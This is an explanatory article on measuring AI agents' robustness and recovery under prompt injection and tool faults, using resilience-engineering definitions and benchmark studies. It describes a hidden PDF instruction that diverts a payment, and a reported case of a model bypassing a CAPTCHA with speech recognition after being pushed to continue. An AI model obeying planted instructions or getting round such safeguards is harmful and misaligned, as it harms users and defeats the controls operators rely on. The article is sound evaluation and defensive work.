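# Robustness, Resilience and Recovery in the Evaluation of AI Agents

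## What robustness, resilience and recovery mean

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system, and acting on what they return. Evaluators test how agents cope when someone attacks them or when their tools break, and they describe the results using the terms robustness, resilience and recovery. Engineers had already used these terms for decades about bridges, power grids, hospitals and computer networks, without agreeing on what they mean. A single "resilience score" therefore reflects only one of several meanings, and an agent that scores well on one can score badly on another.

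In an invented example, a company has an agent read the supplier invoices that came in overnight, check each one against its purchase order, and pay those that match. The fourth invoice is a PDF containing a notice, in white text on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks and has a new account number. The agent updates the supplier's record and sends $4,000 to the new account, which belongs to a thief. On the fifth invoice, the payment tool returns a timeout. The payment has gone through, but the error message doesn't indicate this, so the agent tries again and pays the supplier twice. Twenty steps later, while adding up the day's payments, the agent finds that the total is too high, traces the excess to the duplicate, and requests and receives a refund. It never detects the fraudulent account change. At the end, every invoice is marked "paid", so a scorer that checks only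 for that mark records a success.

Evaluators call one complete run of this sort an episode. The language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into tool calls, runs them, stores the state of the work and enforces limits. Many of the safeguards that could have saved this episode belong in the harness. It could have held any change of bank details until a person approved it, or attached a unique identifier to each payment so that the bank would reject the duplicate.

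The white text is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the contents of the PDF as text in one long input, and nothing in the form of that text separates commands from data. Developers can train a model to give less weight to text that comes from tools, and a harness can label such text, but the model still has to work out which sentences to follow. Attackers can plant these instructions in web pages, emails, calendar entries, code comments or anything else an agent might read.

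The timeout is a tool fault, a failure in something the agent depends on, with no attacker behind it. Some faults are obvious, such as an error code or a refused connection. Others are silent, such as an outdated price, a list that stops halfway or a partly written record. The timeout is in between, because the agent learns that something went wrong but not whether the money moved. Past experience also helps predict faults better than attacks. A payment system that timed out once in a thousand calls last month will probably time out at a similar rate this month, whereas an attacker who failed will try something else.

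Injections and faults are both disturbances, meaning anything that pushes an episode off its normal course. The agent had no defence against the injection and did not recover from the altered account. It did not withstand the timeout either, but it recovered from the duplicate payment, though late and with extra work. A single grade for the whole episode would leave out most of these differences.

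### Woods's four uses of "resilience"

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, helped found the field of resilience engineering in the early 2000s, after several NASA accidents, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. By the mid-2010s, the word "resilience" had become so popular that Woods (2015) sorted its technical uses into four groups in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*.

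Some people use "resilience" to mean rebound, a return to equilibrium after a disturbance, such as the refund of the duplicate payment. Others use it as another word for robustness, and call a system resilient if it absorbs a wide range of disturbances without failing. An invoice agent that read the white text and kept using the old account number would be robust in this sense. Woods prefers a third meaning, graceful extensibility, which is the ability to stretch when a surprise challenges the system's boundaries. The fourth, sustained adaptability, belongs to networks of people and machines whose design lets them keep adapting as conditions change over the years. If it could be seen anywhere, it would be in how a company's agents, engineers and approval rules came through a long succession of new attacks, not in any single episode.

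Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to keep meeting its most important goals in a situation that its normal way of working could not handle, by bringing in new resources, responses, relationships and priorities. Every system has finite resources, so it can handle only a limited range of conditions, called its envelope. Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* describes the edge of that envelope as a transition zone that can be sharp or blurred, fixed or moving, and that the people in charge often locate wrongly. A brittle system collapses soon after events push it across that zone.

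The standard case is the hospital emergency room after a mass-casualty event. In an interview, Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods explained that the emergency room copes on its own up to a point, then needs staff, space and diagnostic help from the rest of the hospital. He concludes that no unit can have enough extensibility by itself. If he is right, much of what an agent could use to extend its capacity lies outside the model, such as a person to ask, a second route for payments or permission to stop. A test that puts the agent in a simulated office with nobody to call removes most of these resources, so its results describe only the agent working alone.

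Woods proposes measuring saturation, which is how much of its room for manoeuvre a system has used up on present demands, leaving little for the next one. The idea applies easily to agents. Suppose a harness allows 50 tool calls per episode, and an agent uses 45 of them on retries before finishing its task. One more fault would probably have made the agent fail, but the success rate counts this episode the same as one that took ten calls.

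Graceful degradation differs from graceful extensibility. A system degrades gracefully if it keeps providing some of its functions, at lower quality, when parts of it fail. *Resilience* (2025), an essay from the software-operations blog Surfing Complexity, gives the example of a web application that loses a few features or shuts out some users instead of returning an error page to everybody. Graceful extensibility requires more, because the system has to change itself so that it can now handle the shock, and do so fast enough to limit the harm. If its payment tool is down, an invoice agent degrades gracefully if it still checks the invoices and lists those to pay. It shows graceful extensibility if it finds a new and safe way to get the urgent suppliers paid in a breakdown that no one had planned for. In the Increment interview, Woods classes the degraded mode as robustness, because designers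 build it in advance for a threat they understand.

Research on AI agents has already blurred this distinction. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), by a Chinese and Singaporean team, borrows Woods's vocabulary to test embodied agents, which act through a robot's body, on 400 household tasks in a simulator. It uses "graceful extensibility" to mean that performance declines gradually and predictably as the testers increase the stress. This is useful to measure, but in Woods's terms it is graceful degradation. A prepared test can measure extensibility to some extent, because a disturbance that the tester planned can still surprise an agent whose developers never saw that kind of disturbance. Once developers start to train against the test, it measures robustness instead.

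### Adjustment and adversaries

Erik Hollnagel, who edited the field's first book with Woods and Nancy Leveson, emphasized adjustment. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (Hollnagel, 2009) proposes a working definition in which a resilient system can effectively "adjust its functioning prior to, during, or following changes and disturbances". It adjusts so that it can keep performing as required, both after a disruption or major mishap and under continuous stress.

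"Prior to" is the part that agent evaluations most easily miss. An invoice agent that asks a person to confirm every new bank account, or that records each payment before making it, has adjusted before anything went wrong. A test that starts measuring when the disturbance occurs can capture this preparation only indirectly, through the smaller loss that follows. Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that organisations, too, must have the capacity to adapt before the disruption that requires it.

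Hollnagel has kept widening the definition of resilience. The 2006 version was an organisation's ability to maintain or regain a stable state. By 2010 the definition had dropped the stable state, and a system was resilient if it could sustain required operations "under both expected and unexpected conditions". *Resilience Engineering* presents these versions alongside a later one, which adds opportunities to the events that a resilient system should respond to. This extends the concept well beyond safety, as Hollnagel intends. Hollnagel also objects to defining resilience by its opposite, which Woods does by contrasting it with brittleness.

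In computer security, definitions of resilience also have to account for an opponent. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to adverse conditions, stresses, attacks and compromises in any system that uses computing resources. For the invoice agent, anticipating might mean having a cap on what it can pay without approval. Withstanding means leaving the account number unchanged. Recovering means that someone restores the true number and tries to get the money back, and adapting means that the company changes its rules so that the same trick fails next time.

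Ross and colleagues assume that the adversary will get through and establish a long-term presence. They note that intruders can remain undetected for months or years, and may never be found. Many of the techniques in the guide therefore do not depend on detecting the attack. The attack in the invoice example also persists. The false account number stays in the supplier database after the episode ends, and every later payment to that supplier goes to the thief. An evaluator who scores each episode separately and resets the database in between counts only one wrong payment.

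The same guide includes a definition from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers. Once a resilient system has absorbed a disruption, its performance must return to a level that its users can accept, and must then stay there for long enough. Many tests leave out the last requirement. An agent that returns to normal for three steps and then repeats the error does not meet it.

### Where the definitions conflict

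These definitions concern roughly the same events but differ in how they relate robustness to resilience. *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities* (Bruneau et al., 2003), a study of how towns come through earthquakes, divides resilience into four components. Robustness is the strength to take a given stress without losing function, redundancy is the availability of substitutes, resourcefulness is the ability to spot problems and mobilise help, and rapidity is the speed of repair. On this account, a stronger hospital building makes a town more resilient because robustness is part of resilience.

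Woods uses robustness to mean handling threats that designers know and understand, and resilience to mean handling challenges that nobody yet understands. The distinction draws on a trade-off described by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who found that systems built to withstand expected disturbances can be fragile to unexpected ones and to flaws in their own design. Woods also argues that as systems become larger and more interdependent, their average performance improves, but large collapses make up a growing proportion of what happens.

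If agents follow this pattern, the average drop in success rate from undisturbed to disturbed episodes could shrink while the danger of disaster grows. Woods's evidence for the pattern comes from organisations in spaceflight and emergency medicine, and from outages at web companies. None of it concerns language models, and a developer could reasonably hope that better training against known attacks also helps against some unknown ones. Still, the possibility that agents follow this pattern is a good reason not to call a system "resilient" if it has only passed tests its designers expected.

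Other sources distinguish robustness from resilience differently. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, describes resilience as a compromise between robustness and adaptivity, and warns that maximising performance often reduces resilience. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), which compares humans and language models in groups, robustness means resisting change without reorganising, and resilience goes beyond that. NIST's framework for managing AI risks, as quoted by Enterprise AI World, counts an AI system as resilient if it can "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". NIST therefore treats graceful degradation as part of resilience, whereas Woods treats it as part of robustness. SEBoK's *System Resilience*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, lists avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity as the three basic objectives,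 and does not include adapting at that level.

The confusion is old and well documented. Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, cite a review that compared 251 definitions of resilience. Galaitsi, Keisler and colleagues (2020), in *The Need to Reconcile Concepts that Characterize Systems Facing Threats*, asked eleven experts, most of them editors of academic journals, what kind of threat and response each of nine such terms implied. They found little consensus, and one expert suspected that a second interview would produce different answers. But the most common answers linked robustness with a focused response to a particular type of threat, and resilience with a broad response to many threats, including new ones. This distinction is close to Woods's, though answers from eleven experts who disagreed with one another are weak evidence for any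 usage.

How testers define resilience determines what they count. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, defines it as withstanding, adapting to and recovering from disruption. Its measure of multi-step task resilience divides the number of tasks in which the agent recovered from its own errors or ambiguities by the number of all multi-step tasks. An agent that goes wrong in 10 tasks out of 100 and recovers every time scores 10%. An agent that goes wrong in 60 and recovers in 30 scores 30%, although it fails to recover in the other 30. The formula counts only recoveries, so it gives no credit for withstanding disruption, and an agent can score higher by going wrong more often.

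From here on, robustness means the ability to keep performing under a specified set of disturbances. Recovery means the return to a stated acceptable condition after a loss of performance or safety. Resilience means the wider ability to withstand, recover from and adapt to disturbances, including unforeseen ones. This usage follows Bruneau and NIST in treating robustness as part of resilience, and Woods in tying robustness to listed disturbances. Robust control in engineering also deals with a well-defined set of disturbances. *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex Systems and Networks* (Yu, Rao and colleagues, 2018) compares that tradition with resilience engineering.

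The main reason for this choice of terms is that a benchmark tests only the attacks and faults its designers picked, so an agent's success under them is robustness to those attacks and faults. Recovery needs a separate term because it can be observed only in episodes where the agent falters. The results of a perfectly robust agent therefore provide no evidence about how well it recovers. The drawback of this choice is that no benchmark result can be called resilience.

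### The performance curve and the area above it

Engineers who study infrastructure depict a disruption by plotting the quality of the service, Q(t), against time on a scale from 0 to 100%. Quality stays at 100% until the disturbance strikes at time t₀. It then drops, may stay low while people find out what has happened, and climbs until it reaches 100% again at time t₁. Mentges and colleagues found that authors give the phases of this curve many different names but largely agree on their order and on where each begins and ends.

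The height of the curve's lowest point shows robustness to this one disturbance, since many authors measure robustness by how little performance the system loses. Recovery is the rise from that point. What NIST calls anticipation happens before t₀, where the line is flat, so the curve does not show it. Adaptation shows only on the next curve, if a similar disturbance causes a smaller drop.

To draw the curve for an agent, the tester has to decide what Q measures. For a service that runs many episodes at once, Q could be the share of tasks due each minute that the agents complete correctly. Within a single episode, it could be progress towards the goal. The choice can greatly change the curve. In the invoice example, a curve of invoices marked "paid" hardly dips, while a curve of payments that reached the right account falls at the fourth invoice and never gets back to 100.

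Bruneau and colleagues turned the curve into a number by taking the area between it and the 100% line:

$$R = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \bigl(100 - Q(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

R measures the loss of resilience, so a smaller value is better. If time is in minutes, the unit is the percentage-point-minute, which is one percentage point of quality missing for one minute. When quality drops instantly and people repair it at a steady rate, the area is a triangle, and R is half the depth of the drop multiplied by the time to full repair.

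Suppose that an injected instruction spreads through a customer-service system and quality falls to 50%, and that the operators repair it linearly in 10 minutes. The loss is ½ × 50 × 10 = 250 percentage-point-minutes. In another system, a faulty tool brings quality down to 75% and a linear repair takes 20 minutes. The loss is ½ × 25 × 20, which is again 250. Other shapes give the same figure:

| Lowest quality | Course of the repair | Time to full quality | Loss (percentage-point-minutes) |
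|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Steady climb | 10 minutes | 250 |
| 75% | Steady climb | 20 minutes | 250 |
| 0% | No service, then instant repair | 2.5 minutes | 250 |
| 95% | Constant slight loss, then instant repair | 50 minutes | 250 |

Few operators would treat these four as equally bad. If quality below 60% has an irreversible effect, such as a missed legal deadline, the system that fell to 50% has failed and the one that fell to 75% has not. If the contract requires full service to be restored within 15 minutes, only the system that fell to 75% has failed. NIST asks people who measure the robustness of AI systems to consider that some failures cause greater harm. The integral does not reflect this, because it gives every missing point in every minute the same weight.

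Averaging over time does not distinguish the drop to 50% from the drop to 75%, because both come out as a mean loss of 12.5 points over a common window of 20 minutes. An average drop over test episodes discards even more information, since it usually rests on a single success or failure mark at the end of each episode. In the household experiment in *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, two of the methods tested, Reflexion and CoPAL, completed 56.3% and 55.8% of their tasks, a difference too small to act on, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8. The paper defines recovery cost as the extra planning, movement and risk between the first departure from normal execution and the return to it, relative to the work that remained. The exact factor depends on how the paper combines these measures, and the homes were simulated, but such a large gap between methods with nearly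 equal success rates is hard to attribute to the formula.

The integral also requires quality to return to 100%. If it never does, there is no t₁, and the measured loss grows for as long as the observation continues. An agent that falls to 90% and stays there has lost 100 percentage-point-minutes after ten minutes and 1,000 after a hundred, so the figure means little unless the tester also states how long the observation lasted and whether quality recovered.

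## Defining the system, the disturbance and the limits before testing

The meaning of a robustness or recovery figure depends on several choices, including how long the evaluator observes the system. The evaluator also has to decide where the system under test ends, what disturbs it, which clean episodes to compare it with, what to record, who may repair the damage and what result would be good enough. Evaluators who decide these things differently can watch the same episode and report opposite results.

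### The system boundary

Suppose a refund agent looks up an order and the lookup times out. The model abandons the lookup and starts writing an apology to the customer. The harness, which has a rule for timeouts, repeats the lookup and passes the order to the model, and the refund goes through. An evaluator testing the model alone should record a failure, because the model abandoned the lookup, but one testing the model together with its harness should record a recovery. If the harness had also failed, a clerk might have finished the refund by hand, and then only the company's refund service as a whole would have recovered.

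*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two episodes in which the harness changed the outcome. The task was to move a text box in an image. Both times, the model, Kimi K3, started the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked the command to quit, so GIMP waited for input that never came. One harness, PI, sets no default time limit on commands, so the episode hung until the 40-minute deadline and scored zero. The other, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi K3 then worked out what was wrong, found that GIMP had already saved the new image, checked it and finished with full marks after 11 minutes.

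Li and colleagues point out that the failed episode is not evidence that Kimi K3 cannot recover, because the model never received an error to respond to. They also call the successful episode partly lucky, since the image happened to be there already. Across the failures they coded by hand, the model initiated 180 of the 192 responses. The harness helped mainly by letting the model detect that something had failed.

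In other set-ups, the harness does nearly all the recovering. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which an agent fetches trade records page by page from a simulated service that returns errors and duplicates. In the original version, the harness retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models each scored a perfect 1.000 for correct records. When the researchers left those decisions to the models, four kept their perfect score, one fell to 0.400 and two fell to zero. One of the zeros came from a model that never submitted anything, and each score rests on only five runs, so the spread is only a rough measure of skill at handling faults, but it does show that the original score reflected the harness's fault handling rather than the models'.

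Under their rule, a score supports a claim about a model only if the model made the decisions the claim is about. Otherwise, the evaluator should either let the model make those decisions or report the score as the whole system's.

It is less clear how much the harness usually matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models under three harnesses on 100 coding tasks. Changing only the harness changed success rates by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing only the model changed them by 2.5 to 5. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), with 642 coding tasks, attributes 0.3% of the variance in success to the harness and 2.7% to the model. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 67 to 90% of task chains got the same verdict after a change of harness, and none of the alternative harnesses raised any model's success rate.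 Some of the remaining verdicts might have changed even if the same harness had been rerun. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that a claim about a harness depends on whether swapping it changes the score more than rerunning the same harness does.

The weakest harness in the three-by-three experiment had no retries or error recovery, while the strongest could validate outputs and roll back to a checkpoint. The two studies that found small effects instead used ordinary coding tasks to compare harnesses that developers already use. The harness therefore probably matters most when the evaluator wants to measure recovery.

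Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a "Harness Card" that lists, among other things, the step budget, the rules for retrying and escalating, the permissions, and the points at which a person has to approve an action. These entries are as necessary for a recovery test as the name of the model.

### The disturbance and the clean baseline

"Prompt injection" is too broad a term to specify a disturbance, because it covers attackers of very different strength. An attacker who can plant one fixed sentence in an email is much weaker than one who can try a thousand versions and read the agent's reply to each. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, recommends stating the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and whether the attacker adapts to the defence. For a tool fault, the equivalent details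 are when and how often it occurs, how long it lasts and whether the tool reports it. Timing mattered in the invoice example, where the timeout did harm only because it came after the money had moved. The evaluator should also state which data carry over from one episode to the next, since resetting the database hides lasting damage such as the false account number in that example.

The clean baseline should use the same tasks, model version, harness, permissions and starting data as the disturbed episodes. If the clean episodes contain easier tasks, the average drop in success rate includes the difference in difficulty. Language models' results also vary from run to run, so it helps to run the clean set twice. If the two clean success rates differ by two percentage points, a drop of two points under disturbance is weak evidence that the disturbance had any effect.

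Evaluators also need a rule for unplanned faults, because deciding case by case can easily lead them to favour one agent without meaning to. Li and colleagues reran tasks hit by start-up failures and provider errors, but counted a task as failed if the provider's connection dropped during the model's turn. Reruns make sense when the aim is to compare models under normal conditions, but in a test of how agents cope with broken tools, a generous rerun rule would remove some of the events under study.

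### What to record and who may repair it

An attack can succeed to different degrees. Baek and colleagues distinguish model compromise, in which the attack changes the model's response, from agent compromise, in which it changes the agent's goal, state, plan or chosen action. A third level, system impact, is a verifiable unauthorised, harmful or persistent change. In a refund test, the three levels might be a response that accepts a false account number, a refund queued for that account, and money arriving in it. Some published attack success rates count model compromise, while others count agent compromise or system impact, so a 20% rate on one benchmark can reflect far worse behaviour than a 40% rate on another.

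Evaluators should also check task success against the facts. The trade-records benchmark originally graded the form of the submission and the agent's own report about it, so invented records with a tidy report scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. The official scorer of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, checks the final state of the database, and it gave a score of zero when the researchers corrupted a single write. Even a correct result can leave damage behind, such as a permission that the agent granted itself, so the evaluator should compare data and permissions at the end with those at the start.

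Whoever is allowed to carry out the recovery also has to stay within the rules. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots. Under three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to solve the test. Two of the harnesses ended the episode there, with a score of zero. The third automatically prompted the model twice to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test, got past it and scored full marks. A company might well prefer the agents that scored zero. For the score to reflect that preference, the evaluator has to specify beforehand which steps belong to a person, and not count a proper handover as a failure.

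If the system boundary includes people, the test has to give them realistic means of oversight. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, lists what an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A simulated supervisor who answers every request correctly within seconds has all four to an unusual degree, so recovery rates from such a test probably overstate what a tired clerk with 300 other alerts would achieve.

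### Setting limits in advance

An acceptance limit is the worst result the operator will accept. It should be based on how much harm failures cause and how much work the staff can handle, both of which the operator knows before the test. Someone who sees the results first can set the limit just below a favoured agent's score, or drop the measure on which that agent did badly. With several measures, almost any agent will look acceptable on at least one.

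*Cyber Resiliency Metrics, Measures of Effectiveness, and Scoring* (Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues, 2018) provides a template for specifying a measure so that others can repeat it. The report comes from the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit that does research for the government, and deals with computer networks under attack. The user fills in the measure's units and allowed values, where in the system the data originate, who collects them and how often, and whether the value comes from an instrument, an observer, a calculation or an expert's judgement. The user also describes the assumed adversary and records whether the system runs alone, with a person watching or with a person in the loop.

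One of the recovery measures listed by Bodeau and colleagues is the percentage of capabilities that return to a required level of performance within a required time after the initiating event. The user sets a minimum and a target for both the performance level and the time. An evaluator then has to replace "the agent recovers quickly" with something like "95% of payment functions work again within ten minutes". The result also depends on when timing starts, and Bodeau and colleagues list separate measures that start at the event and at the beginning of the recovery procedure. If a team takes an hour to notice a fault and a minute to fix it, the recovery time is 61 minutes by the first measure and one minute by the second. They also list the percentage of resources whose access controls stay in force throughout the recovery, which would expose a repair that works by switching the safeguards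 off.

The companion *Cyber Resiliency Metrics Catalog* (2018) contains nearly 500 such measures, each meant as the starting point for a full definition. It omits some measures from the 2012 edition that had proved hard to specify or evaluate in practice. The catalogue also ties each measure to a kind of decision. For example, the time to assess damage indicates what the technology can do when measured in a laboratory, and what people achieve with it when measured in live operation. Similarly, a refund agent's results in a simulator are more useful to its developers than to the manager who has to staff the help desk.

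MITRE wrote for networks, before agents of this kind existed, and its reports leave users to set the limits. Fixing everything in advance doesn't guarantee a sound measure. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues registered a prediction that stress that grows as an agent progresses does more harm than constant stress with the same average. Under the scorer they had named, the results for one model, GPT-5, confirmed it by a margin of 0.011. When they compared the same submissions with the true records, the effect disappeared. Registration kept them from choosing a convenient scorer afterwards, but the one they had registered measured the wrong thing.

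### The refund agents

The worked example from here on is an invented test of two refund agents, A and B. Each runs 1,000 clean episodes and 1,000 attacked ones. The table gives the checklist that anyone running such a test should complete, with the operator's answers for this one.

| Choice | What to state | Refund test |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Model, harness or staff, with versions and retry rules | Model and harness; no staff |
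| Starting state | Data, memory, tools and permissions | A fresh database for each episode; refunds of up to $5,000 need no approval |
| Disturbance | Type, severity, timing and duration | One hidden instruction in the customer's attachment, naming another account |
| Attacker | Knowledge, access, budget and ability to adapt | Knows the tools but not the agent's instructions; one fixed text per episode |
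| Clean baseline | Matching tasks, repeat runs and rule for reruns | The same 1,000 requests with harmless attachments; reruns only if the simulator fails to start |
| Quantities | Success, harm, and state of data and permissions | Correct refunds, money in wrong accounts, altered records and permissions |
| Recovery | Who may repair, by what means, from which event and to what condition | Model or harness, within existing permissions; from the first wrong entry until records, permissions and pending refunds are correct |
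| Observation | When it ends | 30 minutes after the request arrives |
| Limits | Minimum or maximum for each measure | The four below |

A failed task costs $20, the price of having a clerk redo it. A handover to a clerk costs the same. A wrong payment costs $5,000, including any rework. The bank holds each refund for ten minutes, and a payment counts as wrong only once the money has reached the wrong account. The loss in episode *i* is therefore

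$$L_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent completes the refund correctly} \\ 20 & \text{if the task fails without a wrong payment} \\ 5{,}000 & \text{if the agent makes a wrong payment} \end{cases}$$

The operator requires a retained performance (success under attack divided by clean success) of at least 85%, because below that the clerks could not keep up with the failed refunds. With this limit alone, a wrong payment would count the same as any other failure, although it costs as much as 250 failed tasks.

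The operator therefore also caps the tail loss at $1,000, where the tail loss is the mean loss over the worst 1% of attacked episodes. In 1,000 attacked episodes, the worst 1% is ten episodes. If one of them is a wrong payment and the other nine are failed tasks, the mean is (5,000 + 9 × 20) / 10 = $518. With two wrong payments it is $1,016, so the cap allows at most one. An agent that refused every refund would stay under the cap, with a tail loss of $20, but would fail the requirement on retained performance.

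The recovery deadline follows from the bank's holding period. In at least 90% of the attacked episodes in which a false account number gets into a record or a pending refund, the agent must correct all the resulting errors within ten minutes of the first wrong entry. The remaining limit requires at least 60% of refunds to be correct when one tool call in five fails. The 2,000 episodes contain no such faults, so the operator has to run additional episodes at several fault rates to check this limit.

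## Measuring the average drop under attack or faults

In the refund test, agents A and B each handle 900 of their 1,000 clean requests correctly, and 810 of the 1,000 attacked ones. If *C* is the clean success rate and *P* is the success rate under disturbance, evaluators usually summarise such results in one of three ways:

$$\text{absolute drop} = C - P \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{C - P}{C} \qquad \text{retained performance} = \frac{P}{C}$$

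Both agents drop from 90% to 81%, an absolute drop of 9 percentage points, a relative drop of 10% and a retained performance of 0.90. The relative drop and the retained performance add up to 1, so evaluators need to report only one of them. Both agents' retained performance is above the operator's limit of 85%.

This measure is a good place to start because it needs only the success marks that a benchmark already produces, so the extra expense is one more set of runs. In *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, running all 629 attacked episodes with GPT-4o costs about $35, and running the 97 clean ones costs $4 (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

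The drop is also statistically stable, because every episode contributes to it. With two independent sets of *n* episodes, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{C(1-C) + P(1-P)}{n}}$$

For the refund agents, the standard error of the average drop is 1.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 12 points. By comparison, if a harm occurs in 2 of 1,000 episodes, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%, a thirtyfold range.

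Running the same requests in both conditions can make the estimate more precise. If 90 requests succeed in the clean run and fail under attack, while none do the opposite, the interval shrinks to 9 points plus or minus 1.8. The same drop could also come from 171 requests that go from success to failure and 81 that go from failure to success, which is about what would happen if the two runs were unrelated. In that case, the interval remains plus or minus 3.1 points. Evaluators should report both counts, since the drop is only the difference between them.

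Retained performance can also be used to compare agents of different ability. An agent that falls from 40% to 36% has kept 0.90 of its successes, as A and B did, although it lost only 4 points. A company that has to redo the failed tasks will care more about the drop in points, because it determines how many extra tasks its staff receive.

### Points or percentages

The choice between points and percentages can reverse a comparison. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon covers long tasks across ordinary software applications. A language model wrote twelve altered versions of each task. Each version removed information the agent needed, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, and did so in one of four places: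 the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the description of the tools. A second model checked that every altered task still had a solution.

The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. The loss was larger on APEX-Agents in points (15.3 against 6.6) but larger on Toolathlon in relative terms (26.4% against 21.8%). Xu and colleagues use only relative losses to compare the two benchmarks, because APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon does not. Their percentages describe the fall in the ten-model average. Averaging the ten models' own relative losses gives 21.6% for APEX-Agents and 29.9% for Toolathlon, because a weak model's relative loss then counts as much as a strong one's.

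Ratios become unreliable when the clean success rate is low. Qwen3.8-Max completed only 3 of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks, or 12.0%, and 7.1% of the altered ones, so its relative loss was 40.8%. With one fewer clean success, the loss would have been 11%, and with one more, it would have been 56%. The altered set contained 300 episodes per model, so nearly all of this instability comes from the small clean set. Repeating the clean runs as well as the disturbed ones would make the ratio more dependable.

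Some of the differences between models are too large to attribute to a few lucky runs. Qwen3.8-Max and Hunyuan-3-High both scored 64.0 on the clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1% of its score and Hunyuan-3-High lost 15.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score, 88.0, and lost 46.6% of it, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3, or about 4%. An evaluator could not have predicted these differences from the clean scores alone, which is the best argument for measuring the drop.

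The average also depends on the mix of disturbances. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other alteration. On APEX-Agents, the damage was more evenly spread, and changes to the written procedures did the most. Because the average gives equal weight to each of the twelve kinds of alteration, it would overstate the loss on Toolathlon-like work at a company whose users rarely leave out information.

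A smaller change can do more harm than a larger one. When Xu and colleagues gave Hunyuan-3-High a false description of a tool, its score fell by 21.1 points, but when they removed a tool, it fell by 5.3. Each figure rests on 19 cases, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. It is plausible that a false description does more harm, because an agent can notice that a tool is missing, while a false description produces no error message. Xu and colleagues also examined 30 failed episodes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and in 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong.

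An attack or fault can make an episode worse without making it fail, and the average drop does not count this damage. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs on altered tasks used 73% more tokens on average than its successful clean runs, mostly because of a few very long runs.

### Small drops under faults

Alterations like these corrupt the information an agent reads, whereas tool faults interrupt its actions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of disturbance on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

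Their robustness score is retained performance with a ceiling:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{P}{C},\, 1\right)$$

They calculated it for three disturbances. In the first, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests. In the second, they changed the format of the data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently. In the third, they rephrased the instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

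Most models scored close to 1 for faults and for changed formats, but scores for rephrased instructions varied substantially between models. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive because the models handled genuine technical failures but had trouble with superficial changes of wording.

This may be partly because the agents encountered very few faults. According to the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. Since faults are injected into 20% of calls, the agent sees a fault in 0.2 × 0.105, or 2.1%, of calls. In an episode with ten calls, the agent would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one fault, compared with 89% without the automatic retries.

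Rephrasing, by contrast, affects every episode in its set. If the code follows the pseudocode, the experiment compares occasional faults with constant rephrasing, so it provides little evidence that models handle faults better. Software outside the model also did much of the recovery, as in the trade-records benchmark, where the harness retried failed requests. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their faults and format changes cover only some of what agents meet in practice, and suggest that better benchmarks could cover more.

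They average the three scores, which dilutes the one weakness they found. An agent that scores 1 for faults, 1 for formats and 0.7 for rephrasing has an overall robustness of 0.90. They are more careful with safety, which they leave out of their overall reliability score because an average would obscure rare but severe harm.

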